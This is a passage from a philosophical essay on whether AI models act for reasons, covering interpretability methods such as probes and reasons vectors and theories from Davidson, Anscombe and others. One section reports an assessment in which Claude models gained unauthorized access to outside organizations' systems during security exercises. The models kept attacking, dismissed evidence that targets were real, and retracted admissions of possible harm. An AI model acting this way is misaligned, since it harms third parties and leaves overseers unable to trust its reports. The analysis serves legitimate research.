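Neither principle seems to be enough alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those but often leaves several interpretations open. In the kidney case, youth and many remaining years go together in most of the texts a model learns from, so a number that tracks one will track the other. Use can help tell them apart. If the model relies on the number when someone asks how long a patient will live after an illness, it probably stands for remaining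 years. If the model relies on it to predict whether a patient has finished school, youth is the better reading.

### What existing methods log

Causal tracing depends almost entirely on use. In the best-known study, which Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the language model GPT-J the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave that answer. They then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which restorations brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer before the output, a middle layer mattered most. After they retrained that layer to favor "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

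This looks a lot like changing a belief, but the change was fragile. When a prompt started from Rome and asked for its tower, the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower. After similar edits, models treated "cheese" and "fromage" as quite separate things. The method also tests one fact at a time, which someone must choose beforehand, and it has not been extended to goals or probabilities.

Researchers use probes to find out what information a network's activations carry. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board, and found that probes could recover which squares held black or white discs. They then changed the activations to indicate a white disc on square e4 instead of a black one. The network made moves that fit the altered board, so it was using the information the probes had found.

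Training a probe requires knowing the right answers. Anyone can check where the discs are on an Othello board, but nobody has a reliable list of a model's goals to train a probe on. The choice of labels also matters. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that Othello probes give very different results when the labels are "mine" and "yours" than when they are "black" and "white". Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect what most experts believe, since the two usually coincide.

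Chalmers also suggests running a sparse autoencoder alongside a model and recording every active feature at each word to produce a concept log. In the kidney case, the log might list "kidney, youth, survival, examination". Even as a record of concepts, it would have gaps and mistakes. In the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, only slightly more than half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own features, and other bridges could activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

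The bigger problem is again how the concepts combine into propositions. A few features may correspond to whole propositions (one seemed to mark that a piece of code was unsafe), but no autoencoder could have a separate feature for every proposition. Chains of thought and natural language autoencoders produce complete sentences, but these may not be faithful, which is a separate problem.

### Propositional probes

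Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built something closer to a thought log. They worked from the idea that the activation for a word such as "Alice" or "Laos" is a sum,

*Z* = *f* + *b*,

where *f* carries the word's meaning and *b* is a tag, called a binding vector, that shows what it belongs with. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." the activations for "Alice" and "Laos" have matching tags, and so do those for "Bob" and "Peru". The method then has three steps:

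1. One probe looks for names in the text, and others look for countries, occupations and foods.
2. For each country, occupation or food, a formula measures how well its tag matches the tag of each name.
3. The method pairs the item with the best-matching name and records a proposition, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

To find the tags, the researchers erased the difference between them, which left the model's answers about who lived where no better than guesses. They then looked for changes to the activations that restored the correct answers, and found that changing 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough. When they swapped the components in these dimensions between two names, the model answered as if the two people had swapped countries.

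Tests of the probes on Tulu-2-13b, an open language model, used texts that each contained six facts about two people. The probes recovered all six facts in 97% of simple texts like those used for training, in 55% of short stories and in 26% of Spanish versions of the stories. Most failures were partial. On a measure that gives credit for each correct proposition and subtracts for wrong ones, where 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.90 on the stories and 0.78 on the Spanish versions.

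The tests in which the model gave misleading answers are more impressive. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the simple texts, the model's answers were entirely correct only 7% of the time, down from 100%, while the probes were still entirely correct 98% of the time. In another test, the researchers trained the model to give false answers about Spanish texts. Questioning it then scored 0, and the probes scored 0.68. Feng and colleagues conclude that a model often represents its input faithfully even when its answers are unfaithful. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to check a model's stated reasons against a log. However, the probes also showed some gender bias when they matched people with occupations, though less than the model's answers did. Bias can therefore enter before the model starts to answer.

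The method achieves this partly by working in a very small world, where each kind of item has only one possible relation to a person. Once the probes have matched "Carol" with "Italy", the researchers' scheme supplies "lives in". A story in which Carol had never lived in Italy would presumably produce the same entry. This is the same problem as with *kill* and *humans*, and matching names with countries does not solve it. The tags also became hard to tell apart when a text mentioned a third person. The log contains only the model's interpretation of the text, and no goals.

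Feng and colleagues hoped to extend the method to facts that change as a text proceeds. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) suggests that this will be difficult. It tested models on texts in which operations changed which objects were in seven boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes could not recover the full current contents of the boxes from the activations at the end of the text. A log of what the model "now believes" might therefore have to combine information from many places, and someone would have to justify how it does so.

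### Objections to logging attitudes

The philosopher Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, raises three problems for the approach. One is that the probes may assemble propositions that the network does not contain. Matching tags on "Bob" and "Peru" associate two representations but do not merge them, just as putting the same label on two files does not combine their contents. Tsvetkov thinks a network represents a proposition only if it binds the concepts into a unified structure, and would like researchers to look for a circuit that does this.

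This seems too demanding as stated. The words of a printed sentence are separate marks, and they express a proposition because readers treat their order as significant. If the rest of the network reliably uses matching tags to determine who lives where, then the tags play a similar role to word order, and the experiment in which people exchanged countries suggests that it does. But Tsvetkov also notes that nothing in the tagged representations stands for the relation. This is a better objection, because "Bob lives in Peru" and "Bob fled from Peru" both associate Bob with Peru.

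Another problem Tsvetkov raises is that activations may not correspond one-to-one with attitudes. Researchers have found many separate directions that produce refusals, so the single direction that earlier work found to control whether a model refuses a request may not be the model's desire not to help. If features overlap, one pattern of activations might also contribute to several unrelated beliefs and desires.

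Many patterns can realize the same attitude without causing any trouble, but it is a problem if one pattern fits several attitudes, because producing a log would then require choosing between them. How often this happens depends partly on how much features overlap, which Cammarata and others dispute, and partly on how much the rest of the network's state narrows the choice.

The remaining problem Tsvetkov raises is that a complete log would be infinite. Anyone who believes that Patient A will gain more years is arguably also disposed to believe that either Patient A will gain more years or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without limit. Chalmers would restrict the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most significant ones. Tsvetkov replies that inactive attitudes can matter a great deal. A stereotype about older patients, stored in the weights, could affect every recommendation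 without appearing as an active judgment. Choosing which attitudes to log by their causal effect would help, but a simple version of that test might miss many small influences that add up.

This seems to be more a practical difficulty than an objection in principle. A surgeon also has endless trivial beliefs, but her colleagues can explain her decisions by mentioning only what made a difference. Researchers could do the same by testing candidate entries with interventions, including on the weights.

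Some critics doubt that AI systems have beliefs or desires. Chalmers answers that a log can record *generalized* propositional attitudes, which need not involve a mind. Even a thermostat has these, because it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. He expects researchers to eventually replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories. He accepts that an AI's psychology might be quite unlike ours, but thinks the AI must still roughly act in ways it believes will bring about what it desires, since that is part of what believing and desiring are.

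He also has a reply for models whose verdict on a question changes with the wording. The log can record different judgments at different times, with no stable belief behind them. When the content of an attitude depends on the outside world, the log can use a description that doesn't depend on it. For example, it could list "a guideline that favors younger patients" without specifying which hospital's guideline the model learned from.

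Friedman and Duede raise a narrower objection that is harder to answer. People sometimes *accept* a claim, treating it as settled for some practical purpose, without believing it. A model might accept the hospital's description of the patients in this way. Acceptance and belief can have the same content and lead to the same recommendation, so a probe might not distinguish them. Philosophers usually tell them apart by how they vary. Belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations, while acceptance can change with the practical stakes. Friedman and Duede conclude that interpretability has to give a central place to behavior in varied settings. They do not reject internal methods, and researchers could still read the same internal state in each setting.

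### Neurons that speak for propositions

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) start from the concept of a reason. They think of a reason as something like a physical force, which can push toward or against a conclusion with a certain strength and can add to other forces. In their terms, each neuron "speaks for" a proposition or against it.

The method begins with a finite set *W* of possible worlds, or situations in which someone could use the network. For a network that classifies images, a world can be an image together with its correct label. A proposition *A* is the set of worlds in which it is true. For example, "the image shows a 3" is the set of worlds whose label is 3.

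The researcher then runs the network on every world and writes down one neuron's activation each time. This list, *x*, is the neuron's reasons vector, and *x*ᵥ is its entry for world *v*. Given prior probabilities *b*, the vector changes the probability of *A* to

(*b* ∗ *x*)(*A*) = Σ_{*v* in *A*} *e*^{*x*ᵥ} *b*(*v*) / Σ_{*v* in *W*} *e*^{*x*ᵥ} *b*(*v*).

In words: multiply the prior probability of each world by *e* raised to the neuron's activation there, rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and add up the worlds where *A* is true. The strength with which the neuron speaks for *A* is half the natural logarithm of the new odds divided by the old odds:

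*D* = ½ log [ posterior odds of *A* / prior odds of *A* ].

Consider a neuron that responds to descriptions of transplant patients, and four equally likely cases:

| Patient | Activation | *e* to that power | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 2 | 7.39 | 64% |
| Young, has cancer | 1 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Old, healthy | 0 | 1.00 | 9% |
| Old, has cancer | −1 | 0.37 | 3% |

Let *A* be "the patient is young", which is true in the first two cases. Its prior odds are 1, and its posterior odds are (*e*² + *e*) / (1 + *e*⁻¹) = *e*². Half the logarithm of *e*² is 1, so the neuron supports *A* with a strength of exactly 1 and raises *A*'s probability from 50% to about 88%.

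The same neuron is also a reason for other propositions. "The patient is healthy" is true in the first and third cases, and its odds rise from 1 to *e*, which gives a strength of one half. Hornischer and Leitgeb count it as an advantage that one neuron can be a reason for several propositions, because this lets them describe neurons that respond to several things. They interpret a group of neurons by adding the neurons' vectors. Their method requires only running the network on the chosen worlds, whereas a sparse autoencoder requires a lot of extra training.

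They trained LeNet, a small and well-known type of network, to recognize handwritten digits, then tested the method on it using 1,024 images as the worlds. Neurons in the early layers provided only weak reasons for or against each digit. In the output layer, the neuron for each digit provided a strong reason for that digit and the other neurons provided strong reasons against it, as one would hope.

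They then intervened on a hidden layer of 128 neurons. For images of a digit, say 3, they picked the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against 3 and replaced each activation *a* with *m* − 3*a*, where *m* is the neuron's average activation. This pushes the activation strongly in the opposite direction. The network then stopped answering "3" in every case, and the same intervention always worked for the other digits except 1. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because any large disturbance might make a network change its answer.

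The reverse test is harder. They took images that did not show a given digit, picked the 20 neurons that most strongly supported it, and used a slightly larger push to try to make the network answer with that digit. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits, and less often for 3, 4 and 9. Picking one of the nine wrong answers at random would succeed about 11% of the time. So the strengths identify neurons with roughly the expected effects.

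Hornischer and Leitgeb also trained a network to increase how strongly each output neuron supported its own digit. This raised the success rate in the harder test to between 60% and 80% for every digit. It also made the network harder to fool with specially designed noise. At the strongest setting they report, the network classified 44.6% of the images correctly, compared with 27.1% for an ordinary network. A different way of training for good reasons raised the success rate well above 90% for every digit but one, but did not make the network harder to fool. Good reasons, in their sense, are evidently related to reliable performance in some complicated way.

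The method has also worked on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. It identified the neurons that counted most strongly for and against a film review being positive. Changing five of each reversed the model's verdict for 97.9% of the reviews it had correctly called positive. A similar intervention reversed 98.6% of its correct negative verdicts.

### Evidence, or the model's own reason?

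Suppose researchers applied the method to the kidney model and found a neuron that strongly supported the proposition "Patient A will gain more years". Would that proposition be the model's reason for choosing her, or would the neuron only be good evidence that the proposition is true?

The formula by itself supports only the second reading. Statisticians use the logarithm of the ratio of posterior odds to prior odds to measure the weight of evidence. The calculation also leaves out everything that happens after the neuron fires. A neuron that tracked life-years perfectly but had no effect on any later layer would still be evidence about life-years, and it would get the same strength as one that controlled the recommendation.

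The theory behind the method also fits this reading. Leitgeb's *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons* presents it as a logic of *normative* reasons for belief. For example, dark clouds are a reason to expect rain whether or not anyone sees them. Hornischer and Leitgeb say that an agent *has* a reason only when it has a certain propositional attitude, and a neuron's strength does not show that the network has that attitude.

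Unlike the formula, the interventions show that later parts of the network respond to these neurons much as a person would if they took the neurons as evidence about the digit. One could reasonably say that a hidden neuron is a reason *for the rest of the network* to answer "3". This reading would combine the information and use principles, and it is the best case for treating the strengths as part of the model's own reasoning.

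The researcher's choice of worlds still matters. If every young patient in the sample were healthy and every old one had cancer, "young" and "healthy" would be true in the same worlds. On this theory a proposition is a set of worlds, so the two would be the same proposition. Likewise, if the younger patient always had more years to gain, researchers could not distinguish two of the rival accounts of the kidney decision. They can fix this by adding cases in which the accounts predict different decisions, but they first have to think of the rival explanation.

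The theory covers only reasons for belief, but the hospital is asking about a reason for action. A neuron might be part of the model's reason to believe that Patient A will gain more years of life. To recommend her on that basis, the model also needs a goal, such as saving as many years of life as possible, and nothing in a reasons vector represents a goal.

A researcher could try to avoid this by letting *A* be the set of cases in which the model recommends the younger patient. Hornischer and Leitgeb do something similar with a network that predicts people's incomes. They take the proposition to be the set of people for whom the network predicts a high income, and ask whether the output neuron speaks for it equally strongly among men and women. This is a sensible check for unfairness. But a neuron that spoke strongly for "the model recommends the younger patient" would give the researcher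 a reason to expect that recommendation whether the neuron was the "young" association or an estimate of life-years.

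## Whether a neural network can act for a reason

A neuron's activation can be good evidence that Patient A will gain more years without that fact being the model's reason for recommending her. A motivating reason is one that the agent acted on, and being present somewhere inside the agent is not enough to make something a motivating reason. Philosophers disagree about what else is required, and some of their accounts imply that no neural network has ever had a reason.

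### Reasons as causes

The usual starting point is Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which holds that an agent's reason for an action consists of a pro attitude, such as wanting or valuing, toward actions of a certain kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. For the kidney model, the pro attitude would be toward recommendations that save the most years of life, and the belief would be that recommending Patient A does so. Together, the attitude and belief rationalize the action, meaning they show what made it seem worth doing.

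But people often have reasons they do not act on. Suppose a surgeon choosing between two patients knows that Patient A would gain more years of life, and that Patient A's father is paying for the hospital's new wing. She cares about both, and she chooses Patient A. Either consideration would rationalize the choice. If she made it for the donation, the extra years are a reason she had but not the reason she acted on. Davidson explains the difference by saying that only one of the two caused her to act. Many philosophers of the time, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied that reasons are causes. Davidson challenged them to say what else could distinguish the surgeon's actual reason from the one she merely had.

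Reasons also favor an action only under some description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are all one action, but he has a reason to turn on the light and none to alert anybody. Similarly, when a model recommends Patient A, it also recommends the younger patient and the patient mentioned first in the hospital's message. Asking for the model's reason means asking under which of these descriptions its attitudes favored the recommendation.

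### Causes of the wrong kind

Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", Davidson showed that attitudes can cause and rationalize what someone does without being the reason he does it. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief rationalize letting go, and they caused it, but he did not let go for that reason, and his loosening grip was hardly an action at all. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. To act for a reason, a person's attitudes have to cause the action in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

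The kidney model could contain a deviant chain too. Suppose it predicts that Patient A would gain 20 years of life and Patient B 9, and it aims to save as many years as possible. Because such a large gap resembles a textbook example, the model classifies the case as a likely test, and in likely tests it always recommends the younger patient, who here is Patient A. The estimates cause the recommendation and, together with the aim, rationalize it, but Patient A's larger gain is not the model's reason for recommending her.

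Researchers would miss this if they overwrote the estimates so that both patients gained the same number of years. The suspicion would fade and the recommendation might change, which would seem to confirm the life-years explanation. A better test would reverse the estimates, giving Patient B the 20 years and Patient A the 9. A model that acts on its estimates would switch to Patient B, but in the deviant model the suspicion would be just as strong as before, and it would recommend Patient A again.

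Reversing the estimates tests whether the action depends on what the attitude is about. The climber would fail a similar test, because any sufficiently frightening thought would have loosened his grip, even the thought that letting go would kill him too. This sensitivity to content is easier to test in a neural network than in a person. Many later philosophers have made it part of the "right way", though no version has won general agreement.

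### The question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional action without mentioning causes. An action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. An agent can reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that" or "I just noticed that I was doing it". An agent who answers "No particular reason" still accepts that the question applies.

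Language models readily produce answers to "Why?", but Anscombe also thought that agents know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. When someone asks the kidney model why it chose Patient A, the network runs again on the conversation so far, including its own recommendation. A fluent answer may be no more than a plausible reason that a stranger could have composed after reading the recommendation. It may also be better informed, because the network, unlike a stranger, can draw on the activations it computed while producing the recommendation.

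Another of Anscombe's examples suggests a test. A man goes around a shop with a shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he puts in his basket. If the basket doesn't match the list, the mistake is in what the shopper did, but if it doesn't match the detective's notes, the mistake is in the notes. Suppose the kidney model's stated reason is years gained, but it recommends someone who would gain fewer. When a doctor points this out, a model that treats its stated reason as a shopping list will change the recommendation, while one that treats it as a detective's note will change the explanation. Anyone may need to correct an explanation now and then, but a model that only ever changed its explanations would not be using its stated reasons to decide anything.

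### Reason explanations for simpler systems

Much of the published dispute is about classifiers and scoring systems, which cannot answer questions. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, uses Dennett's intentional stance to defend explaining their decisions by beliefs and desires. One example is an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by checking for snow. Its verdict on a picture could be explained by saying, "It believed that snow indicates a wolf, and there was snow in this picture." This explanation is short, and it lets anyone predict how the classifier will label the next picture and see that the verdict was unjustified. Zerilli thinks a short explanation that allows accurate predictions is often all people need to judge a decision.

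He also argues that a neural network doing an official's job is no more opaque than a brain, so the sort of explanation we accept from officials should be enough. A council that bans tall buildings, for example, explains what it believed and wanted, and nobody asks to scan the councillors' brains.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that people who give a reason tend to regulate themselves to fit it. If the council says it wants to protect the view from the park, it will find it awkward to approve a tower there next year. Systems that generate explanations of an AI's decisions have no such effect on the AI. The council's reason is like Anscombe's shopping list, which guides what the shopper buys, while the system's explanation is like a detective's record of what the shopper bought.

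Zerilli claims that something in classifiers plays the role that beliefs play when we interpret people, not that classifiers literally have beliefs. One of his more damaging concessions is that an explanation citing race could be valuable even if the system used only age and criminal history, as long as the explanation predicted the scores. But the surgeon's case shows that a consideration can fit a decision perfectly without having produced it. Davidson would say that such an explanation is useful but does not give the system's reason.

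In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) want reason explanations for a different purpose, to keep a human responsible. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, too low for the shortlist, although Herbert, the manager who has to decide, had put her in his top three. If he cannot find out why the system ranked her so low, he cannot tell whether the ranking reflects something he missed or a bias against Black women. He knows that he would be rejecting April, but not whether he would be discriminating against her, so they conclude that he would not be responsible for any discrimination.

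They deliberately use a minimal notion of a motivating reason. A system's reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output, and the system need not be aware of anything. They also want explanations to specify each reason's weight and role. Suppose that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system might treat the bribe as canceling the credit April would get for her Yale degree, as a mark against her character, or as both. Telling Herbert that April would have made the shortlist without the bribe doesn't tell him how the system treated it.

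That is a good objection to explanations that cite a single counterfactual, but a second counterfactual would resolve it. If the bribe still lowers April's rank after someone deletes Yale from her application, the bribe counts against her directly. Herbert could get everything he needs from causal facts like these, and the example doesn't require the system to regard anything as a reason.

### Graff's dilemma

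Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it is a mistake to describe the outputs of explainable AI as a model's reasons. The argument is a dilemma about what reason explanations are:

1. On one family of views, an agent's reasons are causal or dispositional states. Motivating reasons involve a normative attitude, roughly that of taking something to count in favor of the action, and it is unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.
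2. On the other family of views, a reason explanation interprets the agent, by showing the decision in a positive light from the agent's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative why-questions about the agent accurately, and must assume that the agent has recognizable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions.
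3. So on neither view does explainable AI provide reason explanations.

Graff recommends describing them as causal explanations instead, because talk of reasons could give users false expectations and lead them to rely on the systems too much.

The first premise looks right about the wolf classifier. Snow raises the score for "wolf", and other features of a picture, such as a dog collar, might outweigh it. Hornischer and Leitgeb's reasons vectors would measure these opposing effects. But a person who takes snow to be evidence of a wolf would stop doing so on learning that someone had photographed all the huskies in winter too. Other features can outweigh snow in the classifier, but it has no way to learn from a picture that snow was never relevant, so there is little point in saying that it *takes* snow to count in favor of anything.

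The second premise fits classifiers equally well, and Zerilli comes close to granting it when he says that the desires of such systems are somewhat trivial. A parole system's goal is to assign a risk score, and a critic could say that having this goal only means doing whatever the system does. Learning what the system cares about can't help us make sense of the score from its perspective, because there is nothing to learn beyond that goal.

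Both premises are harder to apply to today's language models. Suppose a doctor tells the kidney model that the survival figures for Patient A came from another patient's file. The model may set them aside, request the right ones and withdraw its recommendation until it has them. It would then have treated the figures as a reason until it was told they were irrelevant, and stopped afterward, which the classifier could not do. On a dispositional view, taking something to count in favor of an action may consist in a disposition to respond in such ways across enough varied cases. Someone could still insist that the attitude requires more, such as experience, but dispositional views do not impose that condition. Whether a given model has such dispositions is therefore largely an empirical matter.

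A language model trained on human writing can express nearly all recognizable concerns, but it can also argue for Patient B with equal feeling if someone asks it to speak as his advocate. An interpreter therefore has to find the concerns that persist when the model's role changes, much as one would with an actor. Graff also requires *accurate* answers to why-questions, and the fact that a model answers them doesn't show that its answers are accurate.

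### Responding to reasons

A less demanding standard comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that people are morally responsible for what they do only if the process that led to it responds to reasons. This has two parts:

- Receptivity is recognizing reasons. It has to follow an understandable pattern, so somebody who thought $1,000 too much for a basketball ticket but $2,000 perfectly acceptable would fail. The agent must also recognize some moral reasons.
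- Reactivity is acting on the reasons one recognizes. Fischer and Ravizza ask much less here: there need only be some situation in which the agent would have a sufficient reason to act differently, recognize it, and act differently because of it.

Their full account also requires that the process be the agent's own, which involves the agent having taken responsibility for it. This requirement is no less demanding, but the two conditions on responsiveness are useful without it because researchers can test them on a model without first deciding what a normative attitude is.

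Anthropic ran a very similar experiment in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Researchers restarted the models from chosen points in the records, edited the evidence the models saw, and counted how often they continued the attack.

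| Model | What the researchers added | How often it went on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the target was real | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was real | 0% by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
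| Claude Opus 4.7 | An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

During the incident, Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but that the company was part of the exercise. If it continued because it believed it had permission, evidence about permission should affect its behavior and more evidence that the company was real should not. This is what happened. The explanation "it attacked because it thought it was authorized" passes a test that Davidson could accept, because changing the supposed belief changed the action in a way that fits the belief's content. Two differently worded warnings both worked, which also makes it less likely that the model was reacting to one particular phrase.

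The same sort of explanation works much less well for Mythos 5, which had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target was or might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued at the same rate. So "it attacked because it believed the target was simulated" cannot be the whole explanation. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, Mythos 5 was receptive to the evidence but barely reactive to it. It would still meet their reactivity condition, because an unambiguous statement that the target was real did stop it from using the original route, although in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

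Mythos 5's receptivity to reasons also depends, rather oddly, on how recently they were given. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted scope came last in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, although the reminder was equally relevant in both cases. People lose track of instructions too, but generally not within three steps.

A third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, showed something closer to a concern of its own. Researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model always took this option within four turns when restarted from around the point where its original target had shut down. It did so 40% of the time when restarted from the later point where it was debating whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic infers that the model was at least somewhat hesitant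 to touch systems that might be real. The first result could equally reflect a readiness to give up impossible tasks. Either is a recognizable concern, and Graff's second premise is that black-box models lack such concerns.

### Commitment and entitlement

Robert Brandom asks more of someone who gives reasons. On his view, people who assert something take on a commitment, and others keep score of these commitments. They work out what follows from the claim, ask what entitles the speaker to it, and object if it conflicts with something else the speaker has said. A speaker who cannot answer loses the entitlement and has to withdraw or repair the claim. Brandom's account develops Sellars's idea of a space of reasons.

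In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tested Claude Sonnet against this standard in November 2025. The model first argued that governments should regulate AI companions rather than ban them, partly because they give lonely people real comfort. When Muhammad asked it to reconsider in terms of manipulation and the commodification of intimacy, it called these serious concerns but kept its conclusion. He then asked it to suppose that long-term studies had found that the companions worsen mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claim and make bans more defensible, but it never said outright that the claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model described revising its view but did not actually revise it.

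That is a lot to conclude from three prompts, and the last one seems unfair. The studies did not exist, so the answer "if the data showed this, my view would weaken" was as strong as the evidence justified. Muhammad anticipates the objection that people hedge in the same way, and replies that people belong to a practice in which others can later hold them to what they said.

Anthropic's follow-up questions come closer to a real challenge, because the models had done what they were asked about. When asked whether it was authorized to access the company's system, Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, and the model conceded every time that the authorization did not. In one reply, it listed things it should not have done and gave up on the task. This is the kind of withdrawal Muhammad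 was looking for, though it could be partly compliance, since Anthropic found that the phrasing of its questions influenced the answers.

Mythos 5 responded more like Anscombe's detective, adjusting its reason to fit its action. When its responses acknowledged some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it retracted the acknowledgment and responded that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2%.

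It is also hard to say who takes on a commitment when a model makes one. Opus 4.7's concessions came from copies that researchers had restarted from a saved record, and those copies could not bind the run that had carried out the attack. Even one continuous run can lose its commitments. When the record of Mythos 5's work grew too long, software replaced it with a summary. After the second replacement, the share of answers admitting possible real-world effects rose from near zero to about 40%, although a summary contains no new evidence.

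Brandom's standard therefore counts against current models mainly because so little persists from one conversation to the next, which is partly due to how companies deploy them. A hospital could store the kidney model's stated grounds, show it those grounds with every new pair of patients and require it to justify any departure from them. The model would then take part in a practice of keeping score, though the hospital would do much of the scorekeeping.

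### Calling a model reckless

Anthropic explains the incidents in words people normally use for agents that act for reasons. It says the models showed biased reasoning, which it defines as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that favor justifying their actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. In July it said the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

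Since Anthropic withdrew the claim, it must think that a model can believe something other than what it writes, and that experiments can provide evidence of what it believes. If a model's beliefs were whatever it wrote down, the July statement would have been correct. Anthropic's view goes well beyond the thin notion of a reason that Baum and colleagues use. It also conflicts with Zerilli's assumption that a classifier's goals are obvious because such systems have no ulterior motives. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise.

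Calling reasoning biased also implies that there was a better way to read the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged that 79% of the pieces pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the model had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, and someone with good grounds to expect a simulation should interpret ambiguous signs accordingly. But enough contrary evidence should outweigh that expectation. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely if the system is real. After ten independent pieces, the odds are 2¹⁰ to 99, or about 10 to 1, in favor of its being real. The actual pieces were not independent, because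 a good simulation would fake many of them together, but the model saw far more than ten.

Criminal lawyers typically call people reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they ought to have known. Anthropic's definition of "reckless" mentions only a propensity, which a system could have without knowing anything. Elsewhere, Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5 knowingly did something that might cause harm, because the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers around the time it committed to its most harmful plan. That is recklessness in the lawyers' sense, and it requires a model that can be aware of a risk.

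Anthropic also thinks that a momentum effect, the models' tendency to continue whatever they were already doing, may have contributed to the apparently biased reasoning. Momentum can cause behavior without being a reason for it, because having already taken forty steps toward something does not count in favor of taking another. If momentum alone kept the model going, and its remarks about simulations merely accompanied this, "biased" would describe the remarks correctly, but "reckless" would describe little more than the momentum.

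The experiments suggest that momentum only partly explains why the research model kept attacking. When researchers restarted runs from the point where the model had recognized a real company, it stopped attacking in 5.5% of them. It stopped every time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. Momentum was presumably much the same in all three conditions, so what the model took to be true made the difference, at least once it was stated explicitly.

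## What has been found inside models that judge moral cases

Anthropic investigated why its models had attacked real systems mostly by editing what the models read or wrote and counting what they did next. Other researchers have looked for moral considerations in models' activations and found directions for care and fairness, neurons whose descriptions mention ethics, and internal changes that remove a moral asymmetry. Most of this work is better evidence of what a model represents than of why it reached a verdict.

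### Finding care and fairness in the activations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines seven open models, each in a base version trained only to predict text and a version trained further to follow instructions. It uses the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts people's moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

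To find a direction for each concern, they started from a published set of one-sentence scenarios. They had a language model write more until each category held about 200, and human experts reviewed the results. A control category contained breaches of mere convention. The researchers ran a model on every scenario and recorded its activations *h* at the last token. The care direction is then a difference of means:

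*v* = (average *h* over care scenarios) − (average *h* over the contrast scenarios),

scaled to length 1. Anything the two groups have in common, such as being short sentences about people misbehaving, cancels out. Anything that differs on average remains, which could include irrelevant differences. The researchers checked that the categories had similar lengths and that the moral ones were not all gloomier in tone. A difference in subject matter is harder to exclude, since scenarios about care presumably mention children and animals more often.

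They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. A post's score, *v* · *h*, measures how far its activations extend along the direction. In all 35 combinations of a base model and a concern, posts labeled with the concern tended to score higher than non-moral posts, but the separation was weak. In the median base model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Authority was the easiest concern to detect, and loyalty was the hardest, at 56%. These figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best.

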